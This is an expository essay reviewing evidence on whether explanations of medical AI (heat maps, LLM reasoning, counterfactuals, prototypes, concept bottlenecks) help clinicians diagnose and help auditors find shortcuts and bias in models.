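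Evidence from real care is even scarcer. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment by Carlile and colleagues in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, where 45 physicians received pneumonia predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps for patients' chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is a poor result for the whole system but weak evidence about the heat maps in particular, since the predictions had no effect either. A study of narrowed neck arteries at three centres reported significantly better diagnosis with real-time explanations, so the emergency department may not be typical.

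### Experiments with more favourable results

The case for explanations is probably strongest in the diagnosis of melanoma. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms and marks the relevant regions of the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, they reported that dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to overall diagnostic performance, and they cite the melanoma study as agreeing with this finding.

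A later experiment did find an improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates for melanomas and for harmless moles, by 2.8 percentage points compared with using the same kind of AI without explanations, which is the right comparison. The gain was statistically significant but small, roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists who read all 16 images. The average doesn't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong advice or only followed the AI more often.

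In 2022, researchers asked 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the abnormal areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

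Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with boxes, and they accepted it faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this reliance without verification. In a hospital with a very accurate AI, the boxes would appear to help, although they seem to have worked partly by discouraging physicians from checking. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images by hand, so the explanations were probably better than a real system's. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can rank the two formats but can't show that either is better than a prediction alone.

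*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three had help from GPT-4. Of these three, the first received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second received a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

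The group that saw the step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

Their data only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the radiologists with explanations also had slightly better advice. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in all formats or wrong in all formats, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and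 the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this comparison excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the model's brief comments were correct. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch more errors. They did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of several options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

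Under-reliance on AI can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They read the scans without AI, with the AI's predictions alone, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, but they also had four times as many chances to make the first mistake, because the AI was right 80% of the time.

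With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For a clinician who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that would mean about 81%. This considerable benefit combines the effect of a correct prediction with the effect of the annotations. To compare annotated with plain predictions, Yesil reports only how useful clinicians found them. Clinicians rated the annotated version somewhat higher, but that doesn't establish that the annotations made anyone more accurate.

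In a small experiment on conversational AI, the layout of an explanation affected doctors' trust, mental effort and speed, but not their accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners choose between three diagnoses for patients with lung disease. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, used the least mental effort with decision trees and took the longest with flowcharts.

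Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, but the cases were easy. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, so even a very good explanation could hardly have improved their decisions. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether doctors needed one.

### Expertise

Medical knowledge should help people reject a bad explanation, and Xu and colleagues' second experiment somewhat supports this. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, a harder task than the one they gave the public. AI advice raised the share of cases in which the physicians' first choice was right by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on their accuracy, whatever the explanation. Lead author Orson Xu suggested in an interview for Zewe's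 *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

The evidence for this resilience is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own and wrong advice could hardly make their results worse. Members of the public started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could drop much more. Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty between the tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more likely to defer to the AI. But the researchers classed people as deferential if all their correct answers came in cases where the AI was also correct. Someone who knows little about skin disease would often meet that definition without following any wrong advice.

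Other evidence suggests that experience doesn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which such suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience more likely to misread mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues discuss another mammography experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical information reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

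Expertise may instead change which explanations are worth showing. With the simulated chest X-ray AI, boxes helped radiologists more than comparison images did only when the AI's stated confidence was low. The boxes helped the other physicians only when its stated confidence was high. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians improved most when shown the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that experts need longer explanations.

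### Type of explanation

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. They reason that a doctor can accept a patch of colour passively, but has to compare a similar case with the patient. Clinicians who tried concept-based explanations, including users of a fetal ultrasound system at six hospitals, also liked them.

The advantage of examples is less consistent than this suggests. The largest study to find this advantage tested people without medical expertise, and the physicians reading chest X-rays did better with boxes than with comparison images when the advice was right. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public, similar images increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice slightly more than heat maps did. Similar images that all carry the AI's predicted label can persuade people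 to accept the prediction. The study of ten clinicians avoided that problem by presenting evidence on both sides, and the clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI.

Strong and colleagues' broader review shows the same mixed pattern. Of 53 studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty, 38 reported that visual or case-based explanations made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy. Twenty-two found that the effects depended on the format, and that some formats increased mental effort or caused over-reliance because users thought the AI was more certain than it was. A study could be counted in both groups.

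### Time and order

Checking an explanation takes time, which may explain why some of the quickest formats encourage clinicians to rely on the AI's advice without verifying it. In the head CT trial, correct annotated advice saved clinicians less than two seconds per scan compared with no AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yesil attributes this to the effort of verifying the marked areas. The result might disappoint a hospital that bought the system mainly to speed up reading, but a large time saving could have meant that clinicians were skipping the check.

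Hospitals can more easily control the order in which doctors see the information. In Xu and colleagues' study, when the AI's answer came with a written explanation, showing it first increased the share of physicians classed as deferential by 19.0 percentage points, the largest increase for any format. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis. Both can be right, since early advice has more influence whether it is good or bad. The better order would then depend on how accurate the AI is and how much doctors know without it.

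### Checking the explanation against the patient

An explanation is most likely to help if the doctor can check it against something independent of the AI. If the AI marks a spot on a head CT, for example, a radiologist can look for blood there. A heat map that covers most of a lung can't be checked this way, because nearly any finding would be compatible with it. This is an inference from the trials' results, since the trials weren't designed to compare explanations in this way, but it would explain some of the difference between the respiratory failure trial and the more favourable work on melanoma and brain scans.

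A clinician can check an explanation, find it correct, and still accept a wrong diagnosis. *Fool Me Once* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that explanations improved performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. Inaccurate explanations made people less likely to accept correct advice, and correct explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with heart failure and points out breathlessness and a cloudy area in the lungs. The doctor can confirm both findings, but either disease can cause them. To catch the error, the doctor needs to look for a sign that distinguishes the two diseases, such as a fever or swollen legs.

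Checking an explanation also fails when the reader can't recognise its errors. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public rarely described signs that weren't there, but they often applied the textbook criteria for melanoma to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. When the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the explanation wrongly matched the mole's features to the melanoma criteria for symmetry, border and colour, for example by describing its two halves as having different shapes. Xu and colleagues point out that such an explanation seems plausible to people without medical training.

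Doctors also have to check the AI's advice, and they don't seem to look more closely at the explanation when that advice is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe.

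## Can explanations expose shortcuts and bias in a model?

Even Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who doubted that an explanation can justify a single diagnosis, saw a use for explanations in audits. An auditor can study hundreds of explanations and has time to run experiments, whereas a doctor usually sees one and has to decide what to do about the patient.

Audits matter partly because many systems go on sale without a randomised trial. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) noted that such trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, and that the FDA didn't require them for low- and medium-risk systems. Earlier tests therefore have to catch as many faults as possible.

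### How an audit works

An audit based on explanations typically goes like this:

1. The auditor collects explanations for many patients, including some whom the model misdiagnosed.
2. The auditor looks for a recurring feature that has no medical reason to matter, such as a highlighted corner of the X-ray.
3. The auditor turns the suspicion into a claim that could prove false, for example that the letter in the corner raises the predicted probability of disease.
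4. The auditor alters only that feature, runs the model again, and makes an equally large change elsewhere in the image as a control.
5. The auditor measures how much the predictions or the error rates change.

The last two steps test the model and don't involve an explanation. If f(x) is the predicted probability for image *x*, the test measures

effect = average of [f(x with the feature altered) − f(x)] − average of [f(x with a random patch altered) − f(x)]

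Suppose adding a letter to the corner of an image raises the predicted probability by 12 percentage points on average, and adding a random patch of the same size raises it by 2. The letter itself then accounts for about 10 points. This result holds even if the heat map that prompted the test was unfaithful, because it depends only on the model's outputs. To find out whether this shortcut leads to wrong diagnoses, the auditor also has to compare the predictions with the patients' true conditions.

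Studying many explanations evens out the peculiarities of single cases, but not a bias in the explanation method. In the ECG maps that Gumpfer and colleagues pooled over many heartbeats, some methods still favoured tall peaks. An auditor who relied on those maps might wrongly conclude that a sound model does not use the low stretches of the ECG. Altering those stretches and rerunning the model would help to show whether it does.

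### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive chest X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and audited them. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones came from the NIH collection used to train CheXNet.

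The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether causes other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler networks lost just as much, and the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The external test had exposed a problem but not its cause. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is medically sensible, but also added and removed markers.

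DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

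DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The most convincing evidence in their audit came from the external test and the swaps, but they used the explanations to choose what to swap. They also had good reason not to rely on external validation alone. The difference in patients' positions existed in the Spanish data too, so a network could exploit it and still do well there. The same could happen with sex, which networks recognise reliably at new hospitals, if men tested positive more often than women at both places.

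### Ink beside a mole

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affected a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

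| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The researchers suggested that the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink had been more common in the training images of melanomas. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the ink.

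This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a shortcut in medical AI, but heat maps were only partly responsible for it. The researchers already suspected the ink and had designed the study around it, and photographing the same mole with and without ink would have exposed the fault without any explanation. The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret because these images produced fewer false alarms than the ones that never had ink. Cropping must therefore have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing other distractions around the mole.

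### Generated pictures of skin

Unlike ink, many features of skin, such as its colour and texture, are spread over the whole photograph, so a heat map can't show which of them mattered. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used altered photographs as counterfactual explanations. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

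Researchers audited three research models and two smartphone apps that assess skin cancer. For each model, they trained generative networks to alter a photograph so that the model would classify the lesion as benign in one version and malignant in the other. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and described every difference in their own words.

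Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference. It usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. It had the opposite effect in one model on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but the developers had never trained that model on such images. The dermatologists also found differences with little or no known medical meaning, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint.

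To test the effect of tint, DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images made a research model called DeepDerm less likely to predict cancer and an app called Scanoma more likely to, as the counterfactual images had indicated. A phone's colour settings could therefore change the result.

They could do this only for colour, because no available tool could reliably change other features, such as adding an irregular pigment pattern, without changing anything else. For those features, the only evidence is the generated images. The images also combined causes that an auditor would want to separate. Darker surrounding skin shifted all five models' predictions towards melanoma, especially those of a model trained only on light skin, but the generative networks might have been imitating either a darker skin tone or a darker photograph. Either would be worrying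 for patients with dark skin.

As with the COVID-19 detectors, an ordinary performance test also revealed problems. None of the five models performed satisfactorily on a set of Stanford photographs not used in their training. The audit suggested possible reasons, but the colour experiment measured changes in the models' predictions, not their accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the poor performance was due to the tint.

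### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the audits of markers and ink, a person could see the feature and recognise it as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one particular answer. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that answer.

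When the image contained the tag, the heat maps of faulty models highlighted it fairly well. But the heat maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, also tended to highlight it, so an auditor could raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model depended on the blur.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heat maps of untagged images from faulty and sound models, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two sets of maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly what the researchers call weak similarity. The maps did differ, but an auditor normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a difference wouldn't show what was wrong.

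The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't use it) to 5 (definitely use it). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
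| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heat maps or concept scores without a warning were less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but they didn't reject it. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a feature that the user has named, so they are of little use for finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

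Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each of several planted shortcuts, then trained another network to tell from a single explanation whether the model was faulty. On simple pictures of shapes, this network was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The network often succeeded even when the shortcut was missing from the picture.

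This is good evidence that the explanations differed, but it doesn't give auditors a working detector. The network learned from dozens of models with the same planted shortcut, each labelled as faulty or sound, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut in a hospital's model has no such examples.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate positive from negative images. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, describes software that sorts large X-ray collections and suggests which images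 a person should check. These tools can catch a blur that a heat map would miss, but someone still has to choose which properties to test.

### Race without a visible region

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally can't do. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, so neither could account for the result.

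The researchers then looked for where in the image this information was. Covering the areas that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. In most cases, the networks could identify race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. They also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. As with the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals, the information wasn't confined to a single region that a heat map could expose.

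Results differ by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound but race much less accurately, and seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A network trained to recognise race also differs from a disease detector that uses race. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the researchers kept all but the final layer of a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. They warned that if a model used race to misdiagnose all Black patients, radiologists would not be able to tell from the images.

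In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explained why this test doesn't prove that the disease detector uses race. A network's final layer combines the features computed by earlier layers, and two tasks can combine the same features differently. Suppose the disease score is x₁ + x₂ and the race score is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features. Two patients with feature values (3, 1) and (1, 3) have race scores of 2 and −2, so the features reveal their race, but both patients have a disease score of 4.

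Gichoya and colleagues recommended measuring a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, which can reveal unequal treatment even if nobody knows its cause. These comparisons need care because the groups may also differ in other ways. In one dataset that Glocker and colleagues used, 33% of the scans from Black patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% of those from White patients, and the Black patients were on average five to eight years younger. When the researchers resampled the test patients to even out such differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

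### A faithful explanation of the wrong target

A model can also be biased because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

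Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one struggles to get appointments and so costs $3,000 a year, while the other costs $6,000. A model that ranks need by predicted cost would rank the first patient as needing less help, even if it predicted both costs perfectly. A faithful explanation might list low past spending and few clinic visits, which are sensible reasons to predict low costs. A reviewer would find no error in the explanation, but one who knew why spending was low might still question the use of cost to measure need.

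Checking the accuracy of the predictions wouldn't have exposed the bias either, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The researchers examined one algorithm at one medical centre and later developed a fairer version.

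A list of a model's important inputs can sometimes hint at a shortcut or bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model whose significant predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer. None of these is relevant to stroke, but all are more likely to appear in the records of people who see doctors often. The checklist also has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is a good substitute for patients' needs, which they can answer without examining how the model works.

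### Learning medicine from a model

An unexpected feature may also be a real medical sign that nobody has noticed. Glocker and colleagues cite the discovery that networks can predict blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. They also cite Pierson and colleagues (2021), who trained a network to predict patients' pain levels from knee X-rays. The network offered a way to reduce racial disparities in pain that doctors had been unable to explain.

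If the network's predictions prove accurate, they suggest that the X-rays contain information about pain that doctors have been overlooking. Researchers would learn this from the accuracy of the predictions, not from an explanation. A heat map might then show them where in the knee to look, but they would still have to identify the feature there and check it in other patients.

They would also have to rule out a shortcut. If one group of patients reports more pain on average, a network that recognised the group could predict pain fairly well without detecting anything in the knee. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier knee X-ray model that could not identify patients' race, so not every model can take this shortcut. A more convincing test would have radiologists look for the proposed sign in new patients, without knowing the patients' pain levels, and then check whether the sign predicted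 pain within each group.

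## Do models that are understandable by design solve the problem?

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation that might misrepresent how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that medicine and other high-stakes fields should use such models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

### Rudin's argument

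Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines an explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of an opaque model's behaviour. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, a hospital could use it instead. Otherwise, it must be wrong in some cases. In her example, an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time. Users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong, so in her view they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

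An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be unfaithful to it, because two models can reach the same predictions from different inputs. US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin points out that the score may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

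The first step of the argument holds for explanations as Rudin defines them, but an explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. In the earlier sepsis example, model A's predicted risk falls from 0.60 to 0.20 if lactate is normal and heart rate stays high. This is exactly true of the model, but it leaves out how the model treats other patients. She objects that such counterfactuals don't help a user combine the prediction with information the model lacks, which is a fair complaint about their usefulness but doesn't show that they are false.

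Rudin's argument is weaker where she concludes that explanations are not worth having because they are sometimes wrong. Doctors use blood tests that are sometimes wrong, because they know roughly how often and can order a second test. An auditor can likewise follow up an unreliable heat map by altering the X-ray and rerunning the model. Rudin nearly concedes this when she discusses the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, which picked up the word "portable" on X-rays. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Her objection is much stronger for a doctor who has one patient, has no time for experiments and doesn't know how often the explanations are wrong.

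There is therefore no reason to accept imperfect explanations if an interpretable model predicts as well as a black-box model. If it predicts worse, however, using it leads to more misdiagnoses.

### Additive models and the asthma pattern

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for one input, such as age. The terms fᵢⱼ cover pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The function g converts the risk to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. Users can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured grid. If all the curves are straight lines and there are no pairs, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

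Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model on data about 14,199 patients with pneumonia, 10.86% of whom died. They wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. Researchers had already tried this in a 1990s project, where the most accurate models were neural networks. But a second system in that project, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

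The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

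The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its graph made this obvious and easy to change. Suppose the other terms for a patient with asthma add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. An asthma term of −0.4 brings the sum to −2.6, or about 7%. Setting the term to zero returns the risk to about 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to about 14%.

The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The rules from the 1990s had not covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns at the time, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract.

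An ordinary test on held-out patients would have missed the danger, because the patients with asthma in the test data had received intensive care too. The corrected model might even have scored slightly worse on that test. A post-hoc check could have found the asthma pattern, because changing asthma from "yes" to "no" in the neural network's input would have raised the predicted risk. But in a neural network, the size and direction of this effect can depend on the other 45 inputs. In the additive model, one graph shows an input's effect for every patient, unless the input belongs to one of the ten pairs that the model treats jointly.

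Correcting the model is harder than finding the fault. The graph doesn't show why asthma lowers the predicted risk, so somebody had to know how hospitals treated these patients. The data can't show how many of them would have died at home, so the choice between 0 and +0.4 is a medical guess. And removing the asthma term may leave part of the pattern in related inputs, such as wheezing.

### Correcting a finding in a concept bottleneck

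A curve for each pixel of an X-ray would mean nothing to a radiologist. Concept bottleneck models therefore first estimate findings that doctors recognise, and then use only those findings to make the prediction:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applied this design to knee X-rays. Here *x* is the image, ĉ is a list of ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The first stage learned from X-rays that radiologists had graded for all ten findings.

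Suppose the second stage is the formula

severity = 0.3 + 1.2 × bone spur + 0.9 × narrowing

and the model rates the bone spur at 0.9 and the narrowing at 0.2. The predicted severity is 1.56. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set it to 0, and the prediction drops to 0.48. A heat map offers no such control, because a doctor who disagrees with it can only ignore the prediction.

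Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing the model's estimates with values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would notice which findings were wrong.

The design gives doctors a readable step in the middle of the calculation, but a deep network still produces the findings from the pixels, and it could recognise "bone spur" by a shortcut. In the knee model, even the second stage was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when they replaced it with a simple weighted sum like the one above, but could not explain why.

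The number for a finding can also carry hidden information. If developers train both stages together, the training procedure minimises

error in severity + λ × error in the findings

With a small λ, the network can predict severity better by storing other useful information in the "bone spur" number. Two knees with identical spurs might then get bone spur scores of 0.81 and 0.89 because the X-rays came from different hospitals. Koh and colleagues didn't test for this directly. But with λ at 0.01, the model's findings matched the real ones less well, and replacing them with the correct values made its predictions slightly worse, which is a possible warning sign.

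Defenders of the design can reply that developers should train the stages separately. The second stage then learns only from radiologists' values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. For the knees, separate training gave a typical error of 0.435, only slightly higher than the 0.418 for joint training and close to the 0.441 for an ordinary network. The gap was larger in a test with photographs of 200 bird species, where the separately trained model misclassified 24.0% and the ordinary network 17.5%.

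Researchers can also search for concepts in an ordinary network after training. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the knee X-rays, their estimates of the findings had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even if the estimates had been accurate, a radiologist could not have changed one finding and seen how the prediction changed.

### What a comparison with past images shows

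Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. It works like this:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, each with a list of numbers describing that part of the image.
2. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² between the prototype's numbers and those of every square.
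3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest one.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each possible label. The label with the highest total wins.

With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. In the paper's example, part of a bird photograph scored 3.954 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training image, so users can see what the network compared.

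These similarities are terms in the sum that produced the prediction, so Rudin, a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, describes them as the model's actual computations. But they don't show what the two image parts have in common. A patch of lung might match a stored tumour because of its edge, its brightness or a texture left by the scanner, and the model calculates the similarity from the distance between lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. Although ProtoPNet was designed to avoid post-hoc explanations, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposed one to explain what its prototypes mean.

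A partial reply from Rudin's side is that prototypes let a doctor compare two real pieces of image, which a heat map does not. A prototype that showed a hospital's marker would immediately look suspicious, but a doctor can catch a shortcut this way only if it is visible.

A close match also doesn't mean the earlier patient was similar overall. The network compares parts of images, not ages, symptoms or outcomes, and its output doesn't show how many healthy patients had a similar-looking patch.

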